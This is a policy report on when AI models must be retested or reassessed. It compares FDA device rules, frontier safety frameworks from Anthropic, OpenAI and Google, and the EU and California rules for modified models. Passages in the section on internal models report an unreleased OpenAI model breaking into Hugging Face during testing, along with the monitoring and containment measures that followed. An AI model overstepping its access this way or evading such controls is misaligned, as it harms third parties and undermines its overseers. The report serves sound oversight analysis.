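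They also argue that many people are very likely to use the product in other ways. Under 801.4, this is weaker evidence of OpenAI's intent than the product's name and design, because OpenAI chose those. A developer might reply that its health chatbot only encourages a healthy lifestyle, but that would be hard to defend if the chatbot regularly named a likely disease from a user's symptoms. A chatbot developer can train its model to avoid diagnoses, but it cannot read each answer before the user does, whereas WHOOP can check every phrase on its screen before release.

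The FDA has begun to consider how such products should fit its rules. One of its advisory committees has discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the distinction between wellness products, low-risk devices and higher-risk devices came up there too. Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA Signals Shifts in Digital Health Framework* (2026) reports that Makary also said in January that the agency was developing a new AI framework that would be more predictable for developers.

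### Reviewing the claim or the function

Reviewing products by what their makers claim lets a developer know before release whether it needs the FDA's permission. This approach also keeps useful general tools available. If every model that could produce device-like advice were a device, GPT-4 would have qualified in 2024 because of its emergency answers alone, and today's stronger models would almost certainly qualify too. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra in about half the median time for a 510(k) on an AI device. Reviewing each new version that way would leave people using old models or none.

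A test of function could also discourage good advice. Naloxone and adrenaline are standard first aid for an overdose and a severe allergic reaction, and bystanders can give both. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that tells someone to give them still meets the FDA's criteria for a device. A developer that wanted to avoid review might train its chatbot to withhold such instructions from bystanders.

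A disclaimer is easy for a developer to add and does little to protect a patient who follows bad advice. As a chatbot's answers improve, more people may rely on them, so errors can harm more patients even as the error rate falls. The claims test also discourages developers from measuring their models' medical accuracy and advertising the results, because doing so creates evidence of medical intent and makes their disclaimers less credible. For wearables, the FDA reduces this problem by requiring validated blood pressure values even from wellness products. It could require something similar of chatbots offered for health, though validating open-ended advice is much harder than checking a blood pressure reading.

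Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one disease. They also discuss authorising the company instead of each product. Either approach would suit a general-purpose model better than a 510(k). But they concede that nobody yet knows how best to assess safety and effectiveness across so many uses, and that authorising a company gives uncertain guarantees about its products.

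The reference to design in 801.4 allows a narrower option that needs no new law. The FDA could concentrate on what a developer builds or promotes specifically for medical use, such as a health version of a chatbot or a feature that interprets test results. Ordinary chatbots would stay outside review, even when people ask them medical questions. The developer is best placed to notice when those questions become more common or more serious, and it can test the model again without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI did some of this with its October 2025 update for people in distress.

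## How AI developers decide that a model must be tested again

OpenAI decided for itself whether to retest ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, since no regulator told it to. For the most severe risks, the leading developers have committed in advance to rules on when a changed model needs a new assessment. These rules are in their frontier safety frameworks and are the closest the industry has to the FDA's rule on filing a new 510(k). The earliest versions set numerical thresholds, but most current ones require a new assessment if a change is "significant" or "material". The company that made the change decides whether it meets that standard.

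### Counting compute and months

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute (training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) had grown fourfold, and otherwise every three months. The three-month rule covered improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which can add ability with very little extra computation. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at each doubling of effective compute. Google's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

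Rules like these are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so it can schedule the tests without arguing about whether the new model is much better. But the three companies chose different multiples for the same purpose, which suggests that none of them had strong evidence for its choice.

Anthropic required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. To leave a safety buffer, each round of tests had to show that the model was still at least a sixfold increase away from a dangerous level. The next round would therefore take place before the model became dangerous.

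### Anthropic's first year under its own rules

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks it had specified for testing a model's autonomy, although on one reading it should have amended the policy too.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
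- In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the late tests, and the company says it used the extra days to improve elicitation. The missing buffer matters more, because the fourfold interval was safe only with the buffer. Without it, a model could pass its tests just below a dangerous level and cross that level long before the next round.

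More effort would not have solved this, because Anthropic's techniques could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. The company relied on rough predictions and on its observation that abilities were, at the time, improving fairly smoothly with scale. Nearly two years later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale as one limitation of its analysis.

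In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy, keeping the fourfold trigger but extending the time limit from three months to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer and called for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results. It replaced the fixed elicitation allowance of 1% of compute with a requirement to match the effort attackers would probably make. Anthropic now had to make a case that the model was far enough from each threshold, rather than rely on tests specified in advance.

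Anthropic missed a testing deadline and then doubled the time allowed, which is a reason for scepticism. Its explanation is still plausible, because a rushed test that does too little to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe.

### Why the numbers stopped working

When OpenAI revised its draft, it moved away from using compute to decide when to retest a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". A rule based on training compute will miss gains that needed little of it. The framework adds that OpenAI was releasing better models more often than ever.

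A time limit gives some protection against such gains, but six months is now long compared with the time between model releases. OpenAI released three flagship models between July and November 2026.

Anthropic's test results were becoming harder to interpret. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore adopted an additional trigger when it launched Opus 4.5, promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10. The trigger was now a comparison with a named model and did not specify a multiple.

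### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version listed on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It describes the models' capabilities and safeguards and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. A new model does not automatically get its own Risk Report.

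Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. An analysis in a system card counts. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research and development, and "high-stakes misalignment", meaning sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems.

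The policy does not define "significantly". Because the comparison is with every model already analysed, a model that only matches Anthropic's best does not trigger a new analysis. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it based its safety case for Opus 5 partly on the stronger Fable 5.

The trigger also has different consequences now. In 2023 it obliged Anthropic to run tests, while the clause on new releases obliges it to publish an analysis, which could draw partly on older tests. (A full Risk Report must include evaluations of each model it covers, though Anthropic may analyse similar models together.)

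Anthropic has also changed the commitment behind its tests. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.4 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company does promise to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that the risk is contained. Otherwise, a fresh review mainly obliges Anthropic to explain its decision.

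The new wording lets Anthropic respond to a dangerous gain in capability that needed little computation, but it is much harder to enforce. An outsider with the dates could see that a round of tests was three days late, but would struggle to show that Anthropic had wrongly judged a model not to be "significantly" more capable.

### OpenAI's four kinds of deployment

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two levels of dangerous ability. At High, a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and at Critical it creates a new kind of threat. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a level whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report, its written assessment of whether the protections are adequate. OpenAI gives four examples:

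- Every frontier model that it plans to release.
- Any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, including a significant one that only OpenAI's staff use.
- A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable.
- An incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one), with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

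The third example requires no change to the model itself. OpenAI might add major features, let customers fine-tune the model, or release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, so a Safeguards Report that relied on OpenAI monitoring its users would no longer apply. The FDA similarly pays close attention to devices that move from hospital to home, where the surroundings differ even if the device is the same.

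A footnote limits the fourth example. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This saves a lot of work, since most such versions are no more dangerous than the original. But OpenAI can recognise an unexpected gain only if someone tests for it, and the exemption gives OpenAI one less reason to test.

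OpenAI could largely solve this with its "scalable evaluations", automated tests with preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. The framework requires these tests for every model it covers, but not for an update that OpenAI assumes to be exempt. However, the company did reassess the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 against its thresholds.

This framework sets no compute threshold for retesting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on the company's legal duties, depends on specific compute thresholds because the laws that impose those duties use them.

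### Google's two-part test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the most detailed procedure for updates. Google runs a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may make exceptions for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment if it has either meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google believes that the gain could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

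To check the first condition, Google uses what it calls a material capability change assessment. The whole procedure works like this:

1. Google finishes a round of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training, and selects saved versions to assess.
2. It compares them with the last version that had a full assessment. It considers which model the new version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles (such as text or images) and its scores on general benchmarks.
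3. It decides whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If neither is true, no new full assessment is necessary.
4. If either is true, it decides whether the gain could undermine the earlier safety justification. To help with this, it may run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.
5. If the gain could undermine the justification, Google runs the full assessment.

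The comparison in step 2 prevents a series of small updates from escaping review. The FDA does the same by comparing against the last cleared version. Google calls a change that meets both conditions a "substantial modification", a term the AI Act also uses but with a different test.

Whether a more capable model needs a new assessment depends largely on why the developer accepted its risks before. Suppose Google had accepted a model's risks because the model was poor at finding software flaws. A large gain in that skill would remove the justification, so Google would have to assess the model again. If Google had instead relied on safeguards that block dangerous requests, the justification might still hold, if the safeguards were strong enough for the more capable model. The test therefore works well only if Google recorded its original reasons precisely enough to compare them with the new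 results.

The first condition can miss a narrow gain because the gain may not show up on general benchmarks. Google's shorter tests for dangerous abilities can find such a gain, but the framework says only that Google "may" run them, and it describes them as part of checking the second condition. A version that looks ordinary on general benchmarks might never reach that check.

Google has kept a safety buffer, though without a number. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, so that a model should set off an alert before it becomes dangerous. If progress is so fast that the buffer seems too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. When a model reaches the threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level, the response may include changing the threshold. Changing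 it is reasonable if it was badly placed, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know that it was.

### Four other developers

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published one that August. The table gives their position in those 2025 documents.

| Developer | When it tests | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | During development, when performance or abilities linked to a threat signal a need for more tests | A leadership team approves release |
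| xAI | Before deployment, against pass marks such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | A "risk owner" for each main type of risk |
| Microsoft | During training, before deployment and at least every six months, with deeper tests for models that show frontier abilities | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | Before a major update that could meaningfully enhance a deployed model's capabilities | Senior leadership reviews the results |

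Microsoft kept a time limit between tests, so retesting can reveal gains from new tools or better prompting even if nobody has announced an update. Amazon's rule depends on someone predicting, before the tests, that an update could make the model meaningfully more capable. xAI's pass mark is based on how often the model refuses, so a model could become much more capable and still pass.

### Models that never leave the company

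A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public does, often giving it access to the company's code and computers. Models also run programs during training and testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework addressed part of the resulting risk by covering significant internal agents and requiring safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded from several events that these measures were not enough.

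OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. These failures, which no capability score had predicted, led the company to pause access and build new tests based on them.

During testing the same month, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A trigger based on a model's expected ability does not work when that expectation is wrong.

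On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, another unreleased model. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model came near that level, but the update was not ready. The existing framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, while other work continued. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold.

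On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out broader changes. OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from scored attempts. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

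In September OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would make training itself a trigger. The company was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

OpenAI's November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides the safeguards into three stages. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale when it releases them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses involving tools. In August, this rule applied only to Astra. The broader rule means OpenAI no longer has to estimate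 a model's capabilities correctly before it starts monitoring.

OpenAI also keeps training off the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitors detect that a model has got online, the work stops automatically. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These changes deal mainly with containment and monitoring, which can reveal bad behaviour but do not measure a model's capabilities, so OpenAI still needs capability tests.

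Anthropic's version 3.4 also requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, by which time staff may have been using the model for a while. The regular Risk Reports cover such models too, including at least any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The next Risk Report must discuss whether decisions to use such models between reports still look reasonable.

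The internal trigger has recently become more important. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. During the pause, the trigger for public releases will rarely apply, even if Anthropic's internal models keep improving.

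Google's rules for internal use are narrower. Its framework ties the full assessment to external release, although Google also says that it manages risk throughout development. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, such as cyberattacks, Google must show that its deployment safeguards are adequate before releasing the model externally, but not before using it internally. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it must also do so before high-risk internal use. Google reasons that a criminal usually needs access to a released model, whereas a model that does AI research could cause harm inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because an unreleased model carried out the cyberattack.

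### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy and settles questions about its interpretation, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. They need approval from the board and the trust only if their decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

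The trust can also request an outside review. Otherwise, the policy requires one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which can be hard to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the August Risk Report with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

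OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, decides whether the framework covers an update when this is unclear. It also reviews the test results and can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. But it can only make recommendations about deployment. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

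Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, "the appropriate governance function" decides when the exception for low-risk releases applies. The February 2025 version was more specific about who handled alerts. When a model reached an alert threshold, company bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response.

All three companies therefore make the first decision themselves, as a device manufacturer does when it writes a letter to file. Outsiders are starting to see more of the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026 to independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. But under the 2025 framework, outside opinions only inform the advisory group's decision.

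### One update under three tests

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general-purpose model to repair software, adding 3% to the computation spent on the original training. The model's average score on general benchmarks rises from 80 to 81. But in a test on 50 simulated company networks, the old version gains control of 6 and the new one gains control of 24. The developer had judged the old version well below its threshold for dangerous cyber ability, and now wants to release the new one to the public.

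The update might not trigger a separate analysis under Anthropic's policy, because the model is barely more capable overall and version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold specifically for cybersecurity. A model that can break into networks might also be able to evade the controls placed on it, so the gain is arguably relevant to misalignment, but the policy leaves that judgement to Anthropic. Anthropic would probably report the result in a system card anyway, since it tests cyber ability. The next regular Risk Report would also cover the update if Anthropic still offered it.

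OpenAI tracks cybersecurity separately, and a jump from 6 networks to 24 looks like an "unexpectedly significant" increase. OpenAI would then have to run the full set of automated tests on the update, and the Safety Advisory Group would review the results. If the old version was already at High, the existing Safeguards Report might be enough, unless the update had a plausible chance of reaching Critical. But if nobody had run the network test, OpenAI could treat the update as an ordinary fine-tuned version of a model below High and exempt it.

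At Google, the end of the fine-tuning would prompt an assessment of whether the model's capabilities had changed materially. A one-point gain on general benchmarks would not look material, so Google would miss the problem if it checked only those. If it also ran its short cyber tests, the gain on them would easily meet the first condition. It would also meet the second, because Google had accepted the old version on the grounds that it was well below the threshold.

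The requirements would change if the developer kept the update for internal use. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis only if it decided that the gain significantly increased the risk from misalignment or automated research. OpenAI would monitor the model whenever it used tools, regardless of its test scores. Google would not have to show that its safeguards against misuse were adequate, because that requirement applies only to external release.

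Under Anthropic's original 2023 rule, the 3% of extra computation would not have triggered new tests. The rule's three-month deadline would still have required them, but by then the public might have been using the update for weeks.

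## What the law requires when a frontier model changes

When a developer fine-tunes a model it already sells in Europe, the European Commission considers the result the same model, however much it has improved. The developer must still keep assessing the model's risks, because the AI Act's duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle. California instead requires a public report whenever a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, and leaves large developers to explain how they interpret the phrase. Both laws carry penalties, unlike the companies' voluntary frameworks.

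### One model from pre-training onwards

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so the Article 3(23) test for high-risk systems does not determine when a provider must reassess such a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these rules to mean that a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The provider must then also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

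According to the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle. The Commission takes this approach because developers distil, compress and merge their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

This means providers do not need a separate legal file for every version. They also cannot avoid their duties by calling a major upgrade a minor one, since the duties apply either way. They must keep their technical documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that date to the model's whole life cycle. Oddly,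 the 2027 deadline therefore seems to apply even to an old model that the provider has recently improved.

A provider's own later training still counts towards the 10^25 threshold. If a company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and later spends another 2×10^24 on improving it, the total is 1.1×10^25. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

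The Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When an outside company becomes the provider

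A different rule applies when another company modifies the model for its own purposes. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission refers here to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its "original performance, purpose or type". The Commission's own test omits purpose, which is unsurprising because these models can be used for almost anything.

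The Commission uses computation as an indicator to make the test easier to apply. An outside company normally becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), stresses that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

Suppose the original model took 3×10^25 operations to train, a third of which is 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 5×10^23 operations has used about 1.7% of the original computation and would need 20 times as much to reach the one-third threshold.

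Often the company will not know how much computation the original model took. If it cannot estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. The fine-tuning in the example is still far below that amount. But a company that used 5×10^24 operations to modify the same model would become a provider only if it neither knew nor could estimate the original model's computation.

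An outside company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own modification and the data it used. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the model's risks.

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation in a larger model. But if a model took 10^26 operations to train, an outside company could use 3×10^25 to change it, as much as the whole original model in the example took, while staying below the one-third threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says more firmly that companies that modify a model become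 providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

### Large gains from little computation

Like the developers' old compute triggers, the one-third threshold can miss a large capability gain that takes little computation. In the previous section's hypothetical, a 3% update let a model take over 24 test networks instead of 6. An outside company that made this update would have used less than a tenth of the computation that normally makes such a company a provider.

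The Commission's method of counting computation adds to the problem. A company that uses a model to generate private training data must count the computation involved, including computation for data it discards. But a company that distills a stronger model into a new one need not count the computation used to train the stronger model. It could therefore transfer a good deal of ability to the new model while reporting a modest total.

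The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but small companies can estimate it without expert testers, often before they start work. The guidelines also call the criterion "indicative", so the Commission might still argue that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model. That would be hard to reconcile with its FAQ, which says modifiers become providers "specifically when" the compute they use exceeds one third of the original model's training compute.

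A better reply is that the original provider should already have considered modifications that use little compute. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change systemic risk, which implies that the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, supports this reading. Its signatories commit to using fine-tuning when they test what a model can do, and to adopting safeguards that withstand fine-tuning by attackers.

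This works reasonably well if customers fine-tune the model on the provider's own servers, because the provider can see what they are doing and cut off their access. It works badly once the provider has published the weights, because the provider can't recall the copies even if it learns that a cheap modification has made the model dangerous.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter had the opposite worry, that the 10^25 line would soon cover too many models. In a statement accompanying the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would be above the line within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability, which would also help with improvements that take little compute.

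### What triggers a new assessment under the Code

For providers that sign the Code, a capability gain can require a new assessment no matter how little computation it took. The Code combines frequent light tests with occasional full assessments. The provider chooses what triggers the light tests, for example time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, or the tools the model can use. It must describe and justify these triggers in its safety framework. The light tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full assessment, but a worrying result should lead to broader or deeper testing.

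In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must do this before first selling the model, and send a Model Report with the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and give the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

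The provider must update the Model Report, and carry out a new full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools have changed materially, or will do so. Further training can cause this, and so can more computation per answer.
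- People use the model, or companies build it into their products, in a materially different way.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

In the third example, a product's use again affects whether it needs to be reassessed. If power companies began to let a chatbot control their equipment, its provider might have to reassess it even if neither the model nor the advertising had changed.

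When a deliberate change triggers the update, the provider must finish the assessment and the new report before releasing the change. For other triggers, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". So if the original developer made the 3% update to its own model, the jump from 6 networks to 24 would almost certainly require a full assessment before release. An outside company making the same update would normally have no obligations to the Commission.

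The provider then has five business days from confirming an updated report to give it to the AI Office. It may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. Under the Code, the provider must be satisfied with its own assessment before release but doesn't have to wait for the office's approval, whereas a US device manufacturer must wait for clearance.

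Providers that do not sign the Code still have to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

### Reports every six months

The Code also requires a provider to give the AI Office an updated Model Report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. This can look like needless paperwork, since a model does not become more dangerous just because six months have passed. Anthropic's early experience with a three-month schedule also suggests that deadlines can take time away from careful testing.

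The exceptions remove much of the burden. A provider does not need to send an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified. A full assessment also need not repeat earlier work that is still valid. The remaining requirement is a check on models that have changed, but not enough to trigger an immediate update. Without it, several small changes might go unreported for a long time.

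A more serious problem is that the check may rarely apply where models change fastest. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship after about ten weeks, well before a six-month report was due. For companies like this, the assessment before each release matters far more, and it also accounts for most of the burden. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is about four of the ten weeks, although testers can work on several risks at once.

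### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A provider can reduce its work by showing that a model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The comparison is specific to each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for reduced work on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model". Either it completed the full assessment and the AI Office received its report, or it was on the market before the Commission published the Code. The provider must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The rule is generous to models that were on the market before the Code, because they may never have gone through its full assessment.

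The newer model must then meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, both for general ability and for abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may ignore a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

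If the model qualifies for a given risk, the provider does not have to arrange independent tests for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider is also exempt from six-monthly reports and from publishing a summary of its Model Report.

The clause's weakness is that the provider chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, and decides which gains are minor. But it must justify its choices to the AI Office and leave a wide enough margin for measurement error. The requirement to test abilities relevant to each risk is also a safeguard. The 3% update would fail the comparison for cyberattacks because of its network results, even though its general score rose by only one point. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with the stronger Fable 5 would also have to hold for each risk separately.

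If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to leave a doubtful model on the market, though the provider must still respond to new evidence of risk during that period.

These safeguards depend heavily on the AI Office. The exemption removes both outside testers and public reporting, so for an exempt model the office may be the only outsider who can tell whether the provider judged correctly. The Code's drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. An understaffed unit would probably have to accept many of these comparisons without checking them.

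### How OpenAI has adopted the Code's terms

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both the public summary of its European safety framework and the framework that California requires. It adopts the Code's main trigger almost word for word, though its wording is softer elsewhere. OpenAI promises to update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined".

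| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Light tests | The provider "will" run them at chosen trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model |
| New uses | A material change in use can require an update | A change in use can require an update if it materially increases risk |
| Every six months | The provider sends an updated report | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
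| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, tendencies and tools "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Exception for a coming model | The provider "will" release a more capable model within a month | OpenAI "plans" to do so |

The fourth difference matters most. Under the Code, a small gain in capability is enough to require the six-monthly update, unless another exception applies. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could decide that the gain was not material and send no update. The six-month rule would then require few updates that the main trigger did not already require.

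OpenAI's framework is only a summary, and the company may follow stricter internal rules. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason to test models again after release.

### California's "substantially modified" models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. The model in the one-third example, at 3×10^25, would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside SB 53.

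A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on them. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this.

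The statute does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain, in its published framework, how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they interpret the phrase.

OpenAI's framework does not use the phrase. It equates its Model Reports with California's transparency reports, but limits its rules on updating them to models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI may apply the same standard of material change in California, but the framework does not commit the company to doing so. Google's framework, which has a two-part test for a "substantial modification", is closer to what the statute requires.

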